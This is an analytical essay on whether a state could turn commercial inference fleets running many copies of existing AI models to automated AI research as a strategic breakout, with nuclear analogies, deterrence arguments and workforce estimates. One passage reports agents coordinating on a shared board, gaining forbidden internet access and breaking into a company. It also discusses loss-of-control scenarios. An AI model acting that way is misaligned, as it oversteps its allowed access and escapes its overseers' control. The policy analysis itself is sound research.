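# Running many copies of existing AI models on AI research as a breakout route without a new training run

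## What the route is and what would count as a breakout

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialized chips working together on one computation, sometimes for three months or more. A state that wanted a decisive lead in AI would have to worry that rivals would notice such a training run and interfere with it. It might instead start with commercial data centers, which already run finished models around the clock for customers. A government could turn part of that capacity over to AI research, with many copies of a current model writing code, testing ideas, producing training material and reasoning at length. It is an open question whether this could produce a capability that upsets the balance of power before the state starts any large training run that a rival could detect. Most research on automated AI development is about companies, so applying it to a state requires further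 inference.

### Training, inference and copies

A current AI model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights, which determine what output the model produces for a given input. A training run is a computation that sets or changes the weights. Inference means running the finished model to produce output without changing its weights.

Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and counted it as near the frontier of late 2025. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. An American executive order, since revoked, required developers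 to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. As Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training*, neither rule attaches any duty to inference, so a fleet that only runs existing models falls outside both, however large it grows.

Running another copy of a trained model takes more chip time but no more training, because the weights are data that can be copied. A data center can load the same weights onto as many groups of chips as it has room for, and each group runs its own copy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains why the copies can run independently. In training, chips that process different batches of data must keep exchanging gradients, the corrections that each batch implies for the weights, or they would end up with different models. In inference, each batch is independent of the others, so the chips that handle different batches need no close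 link.

An inference fleet is the chips and data centers that serve existing models to customers. An agent is a copy of a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a search engine. Its scaffold is the program around the model that supplies the tools, the memory and the procedure.

### Breakout in the nuclear sense

The word "breakout" comes from nuclear arms control, where it means a rapid move from permitted activity to having the material for a bomb. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) defines breakout time as the time a country would need to produce enough fissile material for one weapon. The usual benchmark is 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

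Iran is the standard case. Before a 2013 interim agreement, analysts put its breakout time at two to three months. It was running more than 10,000 first-generation centrifuges and held about 200 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 20 percent. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 percent, but the Arms Control Association notes that reaching 20 percent takes about nine tenths of the total effort. The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran to 5,060 working centrifuges and 300 kilograms of gas enriched to 3.67 percent, which raised the estimate to about twelve months. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran gradually dropped the limits, and by March 2022 an American official put the figure at as little as one week, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026).

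The estimate moved so far because it depends on how much of the work a country has already done for a tolerated purpose. The comparison with AI is partly apt for the same reason. A trained model and a fleet of chips to run it resemble a stock of partly enriched uranium because the owner has already spent most of the money and effort, openly and for a commercial purpose.

Jon Wolfsthal, an official in the Obama White House, later wrote that negotiators wanted a year to leave room for an international response. But a long breakout time helps only if someone detects the dash early. Warning time, the interval between the first sign a rival can detect and the moment the capability exists, can be much shorter than breakout time. If inspectors notice a twelve-month dash only in its last week, they have almost no time to respond. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019)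 judged that international inspectors would almost certainly detect the use of Iran's known enrichment plants to make bomb material, and that Iran was therefore more likely to use covert sites. The Crisis Group calls this a "sneak-out" and observes that nearly every state that sought the bomb over three decades took that path, including North Korea, Iraq, Syria and Libya.

Two further lessons from Iran apply to AI. First, breakout time measures capacity, not intent, so a short breakout time does not prove that anyone is attempting a breakout. Second, research shortens breakout time permanently. The Washington Institute called Iran's work on advanced centrifuges, by estimates ten to twenty times as efficient as the old ones, perhaps the most important threat to the one-year buffer. American officials later said that even a full return to the deal's limits would not restore that buffer, because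 Iran had learned too much from running the better machines. An AI research fleet would produce mainly this kind of knowledge, which would remain after the fleet was switched off.

### Deterrence by sabotage, and the intelligence recursion

The strategic argument behind this worry is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a rival racing toward vastly superior AI endangers every other state if it loses control of the AI, and has them at its mercy if it keeps control. Other states therefore have reason to disable the project before it succeeds, by means ranging from covert tampering to missile strikes. Since every state can foresee this, none should expect a bid for dominance to succeed. The name echoes the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, but Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress in *AI Deterrence Is Our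 Best Option* that MAIM relies on preemption rather than retaliation, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. To preempt a bid for dominance, states need some sign of it early enough to act.

Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter what they call an intelligence recursion. They define it as "fully autonomous AI research and development", distinct from today's research, in which AI assists people. They have in mind a population of AIs that together design the next generation without human direction, rather than the single machine rewriting itself that older writers imagined. They estimate that even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of AI progress into a year.

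The deterrence argument assumes that rivals can tell a destabilizing project from ordinary business. Hendrycks and colleagues want transparency measures so that states can spare data centers that merely run consumer services. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an essay from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the targets of a strike as the computing and energy infrastructure needed for frontier training. An inference fleet turned over to research fits neither description well, and from outside it may still look like a consumer service. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, uses the nuclear term "breakout" for the distance between acceptable use, such as autonomous software development, and a decisive advantage. It argues that this distance is extremely short and concludes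 that a red line (a declared trigger for a response) at fully automated research comes about as late as a red line could.

### How the route would work

Suppose a government controls, through ownership or law, the data centers that serve a popular chatbot and coding assistant. It reserves part of their capacity, and customers may notice slower service. It then starts agents on the reserved chips and gives them research assignments. Some look for ways to run the model faster. Others rewrite the scaffold, or propose changes to training methods and test them on small models. Others write synthetic data, which is training material written by models rather than people, such as problems with checked solutions or worked demonstrations of long tasks. Some use far more inference on a single hard question than any customer would pay for, sampling many answers and keeping the best.

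The results of this research can then be used to speed up further research. Faster inference code allows more copies to run on the same chips, and a better scaffold reduces the number doing useless work. Improved training methods and good data help as soon as somebody trains a model. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe a similar loop inside AI companies, in which better systems enlarge the effective research workforce and the larger workforce builds better systems. They expect software to drive the loop because developers can put an improved system back to work almost immediately, while better hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction. A software intelligence explosion would occur if software improvements alone, on existing chips, sharply accelerated progress. Chan and colleagues consider this possible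 but call the evidence preliminary and mixed.

Their account doesn't require the state to avoid training. Their loop runs through successive generations of models, and somebody has to train each one. How much of the loop could still work without a new training run depends on what counts as a new training run.

### Three readings of "without a new training run"

In the strict reading, the state trains nothing, not even a small test model, so the weights of its existing models never change. All improvement must come from longer reasoning, repeated attempts, better scaffolds, faster inference code, and the notes and tools the agents leave for one another. Ansari argues that such methods already account for much of what AI systems can do. In his illustrative example, which is not an experimental result, a capability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model answering in one pass might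 take only 10²⁴ in a system that makes up the difference at inference. A more modest version of the claim has better support. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds that a model's measured performance depends on how much inference it gets and how the test allocates it, and warns that an apparent plateau may reflect a time limit or a cap on the number of steps. A rival who judged a state's models by their published scores could therefore underrate what the same weights can do with all of the state's compute.

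The middle reading allows small experiments and short post-training. Post-training is further training of an already trained model, and it includes reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and the training process reinforces what succeeds. This changes the weights but uses much less compute than a frontier run. Chan and colleagues mention repeated post-training of the same model as a possible way around the long wait for new training runs, but add that nobody knows how far it can go. Limits on the size of training runs leave room for such work. The draft treaty of Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but it would not restrict smaller runs. To address this gap, the treaty would also ban dangerous research.

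In the loose reading, the state still does a large training run at the end, but the run is smaller or later than it would otherwise have been. The fleet does the preparatory work, and the state trains once the recipe is good enough. Chan and colleagues note that more efficient training would let developers reach a given level of capability with less training, and Scher and colleagues point out that the capability achievable at a fixed training scale has been rising rapidly as algorithms and data improve. The training run is still a visible step, but it may leave rivals much less time to respond. If research cut the computation needed for a certain model to a tenth, a 90-day run would take nine days on the same chips.

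The strict and loose readings require different evidence. Ansari reports four methods that the policy researchers Pistillo and Villalobos identified for building a powerful model while staying under a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing ones, expanding a model, and spending extra inference. Only extra inference involves no further training. The intelligence recursion of Hendrycks and colleagues does not fit the strict reading either, at least after the first round, because each new generation that the AIs design must be trained at some point. A result showing that agents can speed up training therefore supports the loose reading but does not show what frozen models could achieve.

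### What rivals would count as destabilizing

Nuclear analysts can define a breakout by an amount of uranium, but AI has no equivalent unit, so it makes sense to define an AI breakout by what rivals fear. Hendrycks and colleagues name two outcomes that would threaten other states' survival, and either can serve as the end point of a breakout.

One form of breakout is a strategic monopoly, which means enough power to overturn the nuclear balance and subject other states to the holder's will. A lesser advantage is "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could, for example, wreck an opponent's infrastructure with a cyberweapon while the opponent's nuclear deterrent still worked. A monopoly would require something like the ability to locate every missile submarine, or a defense that stops a retaliatory strike. Superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks,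 matters in this argument mainly because it could invent weapons quickly. Even if recursive AI improvement fell short of superintelligence, it might still put its developer far enough ahead to alarm rivals.

The other outcome is loss of control, where the state's own AIs escape its direction and endanger everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues think a full-speed recursion would probably end this way because present safeguards are weak, but they give no estimate. There was a small precedent in July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents, assigned to work separately on a security test, set up a shared message board, obtained internet access they were not supposed to have and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Chan and colleagues cite the episode as a warning about weak oversight. It fell far short of losing control of a whole project, but the agents needed no new training run, so the concern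 applies even to the strict reading.

Under MAIM, as Hendrycks and Khoja describe it, a state disrupts a project once it perceives an imminent threat, so rivals would not wait for either outcome. An appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* lists fully autonomous AI research as a critical capability, alongside expert virology and highly sophisticated cyberattack. The means of breakout is therefore a dangerous capability in itself under that list. A fleet could provoke a response before it had produced anything, if rivals came to believe that people no longer directed the research.

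## Three views on whether deployment alone is enough

Rivals who attacked a research fleet at that stage would be acting on a forecast of what the agents were about to produce, and specialists disagree about that forecast. *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes some observers who take the growing role of AI in company research as a sign that full automation and rapid acceleration are coming, and others who regard it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

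The arguments lead to three positions on diverting an inference fleet to AI research. The fleet might be the destabilizing project in its own right. Its progress might stall because copies of today's models cannot do the research by themselves. Or it might make the next large training run smaller, later or better prepared, but still necessary.

### A large AI workforce as the danger in itself

Hendrycks and colleagues suppose that someone develops an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace, which they take to be roughly the pace of today's models. The owner then runs 10,000 copies of it around the clock. Multiplying the two figures gives the output of a million researchers, if pace is all that matters. Their argument requires only a tenfold speedup, which would fit a decade of AI research into a year.

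Much of the argument's force comes from the gap between those numbers. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers, as Chan and colleagues note, so the imagined workforce is hundreds of times larger than the one it replaces. Progress might still speed up tenfold even if most of that workforce's effort went into duplicated work, dead ends and waiting for experiments. Chan and colleagues suggest testing the intuition in reverse by imagining that today's researchers were ten times fewer or ten times slower, which would probably slow AI progress dramatically. This gives the argument some support, but the two cases are not symmetrical, because losing nine tenths of its researchers would deprive a company of essential work, and it may have nothing equally useful for ten times as many to do.

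On this view, a state's power comes to depend on how capable its AIs are and how many chips it has to run them, because agents turn capital into labor. A government that already has a good enough model can reassign chips to research instead of recruiting scientists. Before MAIM, Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* had already imagined hundreds of millions of human-level AIs squeezing a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, the policy writer Dean Ball expects the effective workforce of each leading American AI company to grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, almost entirely out of public view. He leaves open whether this would only speed up familiar progress or change its nature.

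In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja used the illustration to make an argument about timing. They were replying to Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who doubted that any state could gain a decisive advantage, since the United States and China seem to be only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state with recursive AI development could scale up its research so much that this small gap would no longer indicate how far ahead it could get. It might gain an overwhelming advantage "only shortly after" it began research at machine speed. At the illustration's tenfold speed, six months of research would bring five years of progress at the old pace, and a rival that started three months behind would end up years behind.

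Hendrycks and Khoja also point out that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that a temporary lead could become a lasting one because AI systems can help make smarter AI systems. Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that no state can base its security on the hope that the companies are wrong. Their argument gives rivals a reason to prepare for a recursion even if they think it unlikely. But company plans are weak evidence that a recursion would work, since companies have an incentive to impress investors.

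Control, as well as speed, is a reason to act at the start of a recursion, before it has produced any results. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that whoever wants to control a recursion must control its first step, because nobody can repeatedly test the later stages at large scale without risking disaster. They add that even a non-explosive recursion might give the first mover an advantage lasting years.

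David Abecassis, another critic, objected that a recursion might run its course in days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. Their position can hold, but only within a certain range of speeds, because the danger must come soon enough to justify an early red line and late enough for someone to enforce it.

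This argument is hard to apply to a fleet of existing models because Hendrycks and colleagues assume an AI that already does world-class research, and they do not claim that such a system exists. Elsewhere in *Superintelligence Strategy*, they call computing power the most robust guide to AI capability and cite a correlation of more than 95 percent between the computation behind a model and its benchmark scores. That evidence supports watching training runs. The number of copies also depends on how much inference each task needs. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, notes that if a model needs 100 times more inference per task to perform well, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies, which would reduce 10,000 AI researchers to 100.

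If the danger comes from the AI workforce, a rival should watch how many agents a state assigns to AI research and how far people still choose and check the agents' work. Hendrycks and Khoja say that disruption would clearly be justified against "a huge fleet of AIs" that engineers the next generation fully autonomously. Ten thousand agents fixing bugs for human researchers would not meet that description because they lack autonomy, and a handful of agents running a small project alone would be too few.

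### Copies of current models that stall

Sayash Kapoor and his co-authors hold that today's agents lack the judgment research needs. In Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they separate tasks whose success is easy to verify from open-ended work. A program can check whether new code runs faster, but it cannot easily check whether a hypothesis deserves more effort, or whether a poor result reflects a bad idea or a bad test. Kapoor and his co-authors credit agents with real progress on verifiable tasks. But in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two unpublished studies, and the agents finished all the engineering but made no substantial progress on either question.

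Running more copies would probably not fix such a defect. Ten thousand agents running on the same weights share the same habits of judgment, so if one gives up on a promising direction too early, many others are likely to do the same. This is an inference from the finding, and giving the copies different instructions might reduce the problem.

Better judgment would still leave the steps that thinking cannot hurry. Normal Tech invokes Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a share p of the work goes s times faster and the rest stays as slow as before, the whole goes faster by this factor:

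1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If agents do their part of the research 100 times faster, as in the 10,000-copy illustration, and that part takes up 80 percent of research time today, research as a whole would go less than five times faster. To reach the tenfold speedup, agents would have to take over work that makes up about 91 percent of today's research time. The formula assumes that slow steps cannot overlap with fast ones, so a well-organized project might do somewhat better.

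Kapoor and his co-authors say that limited computing power and the need for data from real-world experiments could slow progress. They also expect other bottlenecks that nobody has recognized because they do not limit progress yet. For example, researchers did not know how much good practice environments for reinforcement learning would matter until those environments proved useful. Similarly, power supply became a concern only after companies had begun to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers. Some researchers inside AI companies also worry about computing power for experiments. This limit would still apply to a company running many copies of an existing model, because chips used to test ideas are not available to run agents.

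Reed (2026) separately argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that an isolated data center can improve its models only against benchmarks, whereas broad competence requires signals from the real world. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target. The objection applies especially to a state, because a government that took a commercial fleet away from its customers, or sealed it off for secrecy, would lose much of the feedback those customers supply.

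In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. In a self-sustaining loop, each improvement speeds up research enough to bring the next one just as quickly, without more people or chips. Naam still expects very rapid progress by the standards of nearly any other technology. He also admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could well be doing the same.

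*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a post on Noah Smith's economics blog Noahpinion, gives Naam's reasons. In OpenAI's data, AI automates only short stretches of the research process. Each gain in capability produces a smaller speedup than the last, and further acceleration requires exponentially more computing power and money. Naam also sees no sign yet that AI progress has accelerated. The growing need for resources would most constrain a state that wanted to stay inconspicuous, because it would be limited to the chips it already had. In a later post, Naam argued that swarms of agents are less effective than many people believe, which is a more direct objection to the 10,000 copies. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion from economics, arguing that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and that ideas in the field are probably getting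 harder to find.

Part of the disagreement is about what would count as success. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor, and concedes "We are not there yet". Marcus, in *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*, answers that Anthropic has shown only faster coding under human control, and that human-level general AI requires new ideas. Both sides agree that AI has not reached recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about the trend. They also use a standard that favors the skeptics, because Anthropic's definition, like that of the intelligence recursion, requires a new model.

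In reply to the skeptics, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argues in *Import AI 455* (2026) that much research work is routine. He says that tasks such as cleaning data and launching experiments, which take a person a few hours, are all within reach of current systems. In another reply, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Noahpinion, compares AI research to mathematics, where models went from failing at four-digit addition to a claimed solution of a Millennium Prize problem in about three years. He thinks that in both fields, extreme persistence turns up many easy gains that people have missed.

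METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, contradicts Naam on acceleration. It found that AI progress at Anthropic accelerated in late 2025, and guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. Smith cautions that the estimate relies on Anthropic's own capability index and on data that outsiders cannot inspect. Anthropic also employs human researchers, runs experiments and trains new models. Even if METR is right, its finding suggests that AI labor is valuable alongside those things, but doesn't show what the same labor could do without them.

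A rival that accepted the skeptics' case would largely ignore the number of agents. It would watch for the scarce things the agents lack: large amounts of computing power set aside for experiments, human researchers joining the project, and above all the training of a successor. Attacking a project merely because it was running many agents would then be a serious mistake, since the attacker would risk a war to stop something that was going to stall anyway.

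### A fleet that prepares the next run

Kapoor and his co-authors make an exception for work on making AI systems faster or more efficient. They expect quick progress there in the near term because success is easy to check. This exception matters a great deal for breakout, since agents with mediocre research judgment might make the next training run much cheaper even if they can't invent a new kind of AI.

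This position relies on a distinction in Toby Ord's report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) between inference at deployment, where extra computation is spent on a user's request, and inference during training, where extra computation is spent on a task and a model is then trained on the results. For example, a developer could have a reasoning model write large numbers of proofs and programs, test them, and add the best to the training data for the next model. Ord considers inference during training fairly uninteresting for governance by itself, since its main direct effect is to let developers resume scaling up their training runs. It would interest a rival state more, because generating the data comes before the training run and uses inference hardware.

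Ord also considers a faster version, in which a developer repeatedly trains a model to reproduce what it could previously do only with extra inference. He calls this plausible but unproven, and wrote in October 2025 that nobody had yet seen AI companies use it successfully on language models. If it worked, a company could make its best model substantially more intelligent without anyone outside knowing, and its release would be a more abrupt shock to the world.

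Chan and colleagues explain why a new training run is still necessary for most purposes. They list four frictions that could slow an intelligence explosion: diminishing returns to research, limits on computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take a long time however many workers there are. Training runs are the most important of these slow processes. If each generation of models takes months to train, the cycle can repeat only a few times a year, even if each generation improves by more than the last. Copies of existing models working between runs don't remove this limit, but they can increase the improvement each run produces.

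A state could use that benefit to make its training run smaller or later, as in the loose reading. It could also keep the run at its usual size and get a stronger model, which would surprise rivals who judged the project by its scale.

These options require much less than a tenfold acceleration. Hyperdimensional reports Amodei's estimate that individual companies, with people doing the research, improve efficiency about fourfold a year. If a developer used the whole gain to reduce computation, a training run that takes 90 days today would take about 22 days on the same chips a year from now. If agents doubled the pace of that research, the yearly gain would be sixteenfold and the run would take less than six days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would shrink to about 6 × 10²⁴, below the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The calculation assumes that the easy savings do not run out and that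 methods tested on small models also work on large ones. If the second assumption failed, the state would need trial runs at full scale, which would give rivals more activity to observe.

Neither Ord nor Chan and colleagues present this as a breakout argument. Ord writes about companies and the rules governments might set for them. Chan and colleagues come closer, saying that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and that the prospect might tempt rivals to preempt it. They also urge countries to clarify whether and how they would deter a "scale-up" of automated AI research. But they do not describe a government that prepares inside a commercial inference fleet and saves a short training run for the end. That scenario is an extrapolation from their account of the loop and Ord's account of inference during training.

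However, this scenario most resembles the Iranian case. A rival that took it seriously would watch for falling training costs, bulk production of synthetic data, repeated post-training of the same model, and chips moving from customer service into a closely connected cluster, rather than wait for a large training run. Chan and colleagues propose that companies report some of the relevant figures, including gains in algorithmic efficiency and how research spending is split between paying people, running experiments and running AI researchers. A rival government would have to get these figures by agreement or by spying.

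### The facts in dispute

Smith doubts that the whole debate has much practical importance, because he expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike with or without an explosion. That may be right for most purposes. Deterrence is an exception, since a state that fears its rival cares about who gets there first and by how many months. For such a state, the choice among the three positions turns on questions of fact:

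- How many agents of real research quality could an existing fleet run? Hendrycks and colleagues assume 10,000 very fast ones for the sake of illustration. The true number depends on the chips available and on how much reasoning each task takes.

- Can current models decide what to investigate and when to give up, or do they only carry out well-defined tasks? If they can do no more than the latter, a fleet may still prepare a training run, but it cannot conduct an autonomous recursion.

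- How much better do fixed weights become with longer reasoning and better scaffolds? Large and continuing gains would make deployment alone dangerous. Ord reports that gains often level off after inference has grown by a few orders of magnitude, and that getting past such a plateau takes substantial research.

- How many experiments does progress require, and how large must they be? Small experiments fit inside an inference fleet unnoticed. If only tests near frontier scale are informative, the agents will spend most of their time waiting, and the tests may give the project away.

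- How far can synthetic data and repeated post-training carry a model before it needs a large run? The further they go, the less there is for a rival to detect at the end.

- How long would the fleet take to reach a destabilizing capability, and at what point could anyone outside tell? Abecassis's days or weeks would defeat almost any plan to intervene. The months or years that Hendrycks and Khoja expect would be enough only if rivals noticed the fleet near the beginning.

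## How many AI researchers an inference fleet could run

A rough estimate for a real fleet can replace the 10,000 copies that Hendrycks and colleagues assumed. The estimate is the number of tokens the fleet can generate in a day, divided by the number a model generates in doing one researcher's work for a day. A token is a fragment of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. The result is the number of researchers whose work the fleet could do, if the model is good enough to do it at all.

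### From tokens to researchers

Chan and colleagues make this calculation for OpenAI. They estimate that its inference chips can generate on the order of 10¹³ tokens a day, or ten trillion. For the second number they use RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which models wrote an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. They treat such a run as one researcher-day, meaning the work a human researcher does in eight hours, and get

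10¹³ / (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷

or about 20 million researchers. They allow for an error of about ten times in either direction. At 5 million tokens per researcher-day the fleet could do the work of 2 million people, and at 50,000 tokens it could do the work of 200 million.

The weakest step is treating a run as a researcher-day. A model can write for eight hours and produce little of use, yet its run would still count in the division as a full day of expert work. Chan and colleagues therefore apply the number only to future systems that have reached expert level, and they assume those systems will cost about as much to run as today's.

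The method comes from *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, an October 2025 calculation by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's daily tokens in two ways. The first starts from the hardware. It puts OpenAI's computing power at the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, with 44 percent of that, or 480,000, used for inference. Those chips perform about 10²⁵ operations a day, which is the amount of training computation at which the EU begins to presume that a model poses systemic risk. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, needed perhaps 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

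Epoch AI based its other estimate on usage. It multiplied about 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day by 4,000 tokens each, then added a quarter for software developers who buy direct access to the models, which gives 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI settled on a median of 19 trillion, about twice the figure that Chan and colleagues use.

Converting tokens into workers is much less certain. One method assumes that people think at 380 words per minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so 19 trillion tokens would match 80 million workers. Another uses METR's tests on software tasks, in which GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day's work would then take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and the fleet would match 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI's combined estimate is 7 million workers, with a 90 percent confidence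 interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. An older approach, which compares the chips' operations with those of a human brain, gives about 100,000.

The METR figures seem the better guide for AI research because they measure what a model used on related work. They also suggest that 500,000 tokens per researcher-day is low, since GPT-5's entire range is above it.

### A tenth of the fleet

A government that took a tenth of the fleet in Chan and colleagues' estimate would get 10¹² tokens a day, from chips equal to about 48,000 H100s. That is enough for 2 million researchers at 500,000 tokens per researcher-day, or 200,000 at 5 million tokens. Epoch AI puts the combined staff of the frontier AI companies at roughly 10,000, and not all of them do research, so even the lower figure is at least 20 times the number of human researchers at those companies.

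Customers would lose the equivalent of about 250 million ChatGPT answers a day, at the length Epoch AI assumes. The government could reduce the loss by running its agents at night, when demand is lower, or by splitting the work among several companies. Google's models were processing about 35 trillion tokens a day in mid-2025, so the government would need only about 2 percent of the combined output if it could use both companies.

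### Expert work at today's cost

The assumption that expert-level models will need no more computation to run than today's is generous, because new abilities often need more at first. They may require a larger model, which uses more computation per token, or longer reasoning, which uses more tokens. If an expert-level agent needed 100 times as much computation per task, the multiple in Ord's example, the 2 million researchers would shrink to 20,000, and the 200,000 to 2,000, which is about the research staff of one leading company.

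This cost disadvantage might not last long. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists a September 2026 study by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, which found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a hundredfold disadvantage would disappear in just under two years. Chan and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

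A state that trained no new models could not count on the same decline. Better chips account for part of it, and newly trained small models that match older large ones probably account for much more. With fixed weights and a fixed fleet, the state would have to rely on faster inference code and scaffolds that use less compute.

### What agents cost in practice

OpenAI's researchers already use agents for AI research every day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) measures this use in agent-workdays, each of which is eight hours of running time. An agent-workday is not the same as a researcher-day, because it counts the hours an agent runs and not how much it gets done. Before June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organization ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor.

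In a November follow-up with the same main title, OpenAI valued the median researcher's agent use in October at $2,400 a day at the list prices it charges outside developers, up 62 percent from September. At the 90th percentile, use reached $23,000 a day. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2 to 4 hours* (2026) cites the same OpenAI report for an average running time of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

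Dividing the median spending of $2,400 by the mean of 5.7 would understate the cost of an agent-workday, at about $420, because a few very heavy users pull mean spending far above the median. The two published percentiles set a minimum for the mean. Mean spending would be lowest if the lower half of researchers spent nothing, the next 40 percent spent exactly $2,400 a day each, and the top tenth spent exactly $23,000 each. The mean would then be $3,260 a day, and an agent-workday would cost about $570. The true cost should be higher, provided that the spending figures and the 5.7 average cover the same people and the same days.

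Epoch AI used a price of $10 per million tokens for GPT-5. At that price, the 10¹³ tokens a day in Chan and colleagues' estimate are worth $100 million. That would pay for about 175,000 agent-workdays at $570 each, which gives a second estimate of the workforce.

| Assumed cost of one day's work | Whole fleet | A tenth of the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 tokens | 20 million | 2 million |
| 5 million tokens | 2 million | 200,000 |
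| $570 at list prices | about 175,000 | about 17,500 |

Written text can't explain a gap this large. At $10 per million tokens, $570 would buy 57 million tokens, and an agent would have to write about 2,000 tokens a second for eight hours to use them up. Newer models may cost more per token than GPT-5 did, but much of the difference probably comes from the text that models read. An agent works in many short steps, and at each step the model receives a record of the work so far, including files, error messages and test results. Providers charge for this input, and processing it takes up chip time, but Chan and colleagues count only the tokens that models write.

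The cost-based estimate also has errors. The $100 million leaves out what customers pay for input, so the fleet is worth more and could run more agents. But $570 is a minimum price, and a higher price would mean fewer agents. An agent may also finish a person's full day of work in an hour, which would make one agent-workday worth several researcher-days, or it may run for eight hours and fail. The estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. Still, it reflects how people use agents for real research, while the token-based estimate relies on benchmark runs.

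If OpenAI's research organization had 3,000 members, its agents would have run about 17,000 agent-workdays a day in October. The 3,000 is a guess, in line with the "thousands" that Chan and colleagues mention for frontier companies. On the cost-based estimate, a state that took a tenth of the fleet would get about as much agent labor as OpenAI's researchers already had, but it would still have to find the researchers. On the token-based estimates, it would get roughly 12 to 120 times as much. Depending on which estimate is closer to the truth, the diverted fleet might resemble one more leading AI company or a research workforce with no precedent.

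OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power. The question was hypothetical, but the answer suggests that a state would have good reason to move a sizable share of its chips to agents, even if that left fewer for experiments.

### Speed and memory

Daily totals don't show how fast each agent can work, an issue Epoch AI admits to glossing over. At 100 times human pace, the speed Hendrycks and colleagues imagined, a copy would have to write a researcher-day's 500,000 tokens in less than five minutes, or about 1,700 tokens a second. If a researcher-day took 5 million tokens, it would have to write 17,000 a second. A million slower agents might produce the same amount of text, but they would take much longer to do work in which each step depends on the one before.

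Running agents faster means running fewer of them on the same chips. To write a token, the chips must read the model's weights from memory. Commercial fleets process many requests together so that one reading of the weights serves them all, which raises total output but slows each request. A state that wanted very fast agents would have to process fewer requests at a time, so its fleet would produce fewer tokens overall.

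Long research tasks need even more memory, because the chips store intermediate results for everything an agent has read and written, and agents with different histories need separate stores. The average ChatGPT message in Epoch AI's estimate is 4,000 tokens long, while a research agent may carry a record many times longer. Epoch AI says that memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can read their memory, typically limits how fast models write when records are long, so the chips spend more of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's fleet uses between 5 and 30 percent of its theoretical computing power, and a drop from the top of that range to the bottom would cut the workforce to a sixth.

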